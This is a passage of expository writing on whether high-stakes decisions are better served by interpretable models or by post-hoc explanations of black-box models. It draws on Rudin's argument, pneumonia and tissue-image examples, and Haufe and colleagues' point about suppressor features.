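The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. A post-hoc explanation simple enough to read must be wrong about a complex model in some cases, whereas an interpretable model can be read directly. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

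The pneumonia data support this argument because the most accurate model there was also one that a physician could read and help edit. An engineer has to find a cue before removing it from a neural network, and the tissue images show how uncertain that repair can be.

But an interpretable model can show a spurious pattern just as faithfully as a sound one, and the tag model does. Haufe and colleagues point out that even a simple model cannot be interpreted unambiguously unless we know how its data arose. They accept that a model with few features gives people less to investigate, though any of those features could still be a suppressor.

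Interpretable models are therefore the better choice when they are accurate enough and their features mean something to people, as age and asthma do. The advantage is smaller for images, where a doctor would learn very little from a separate curve for each pixel. In both cases, the developer still has to provide the evidence about the data, the label and the results.
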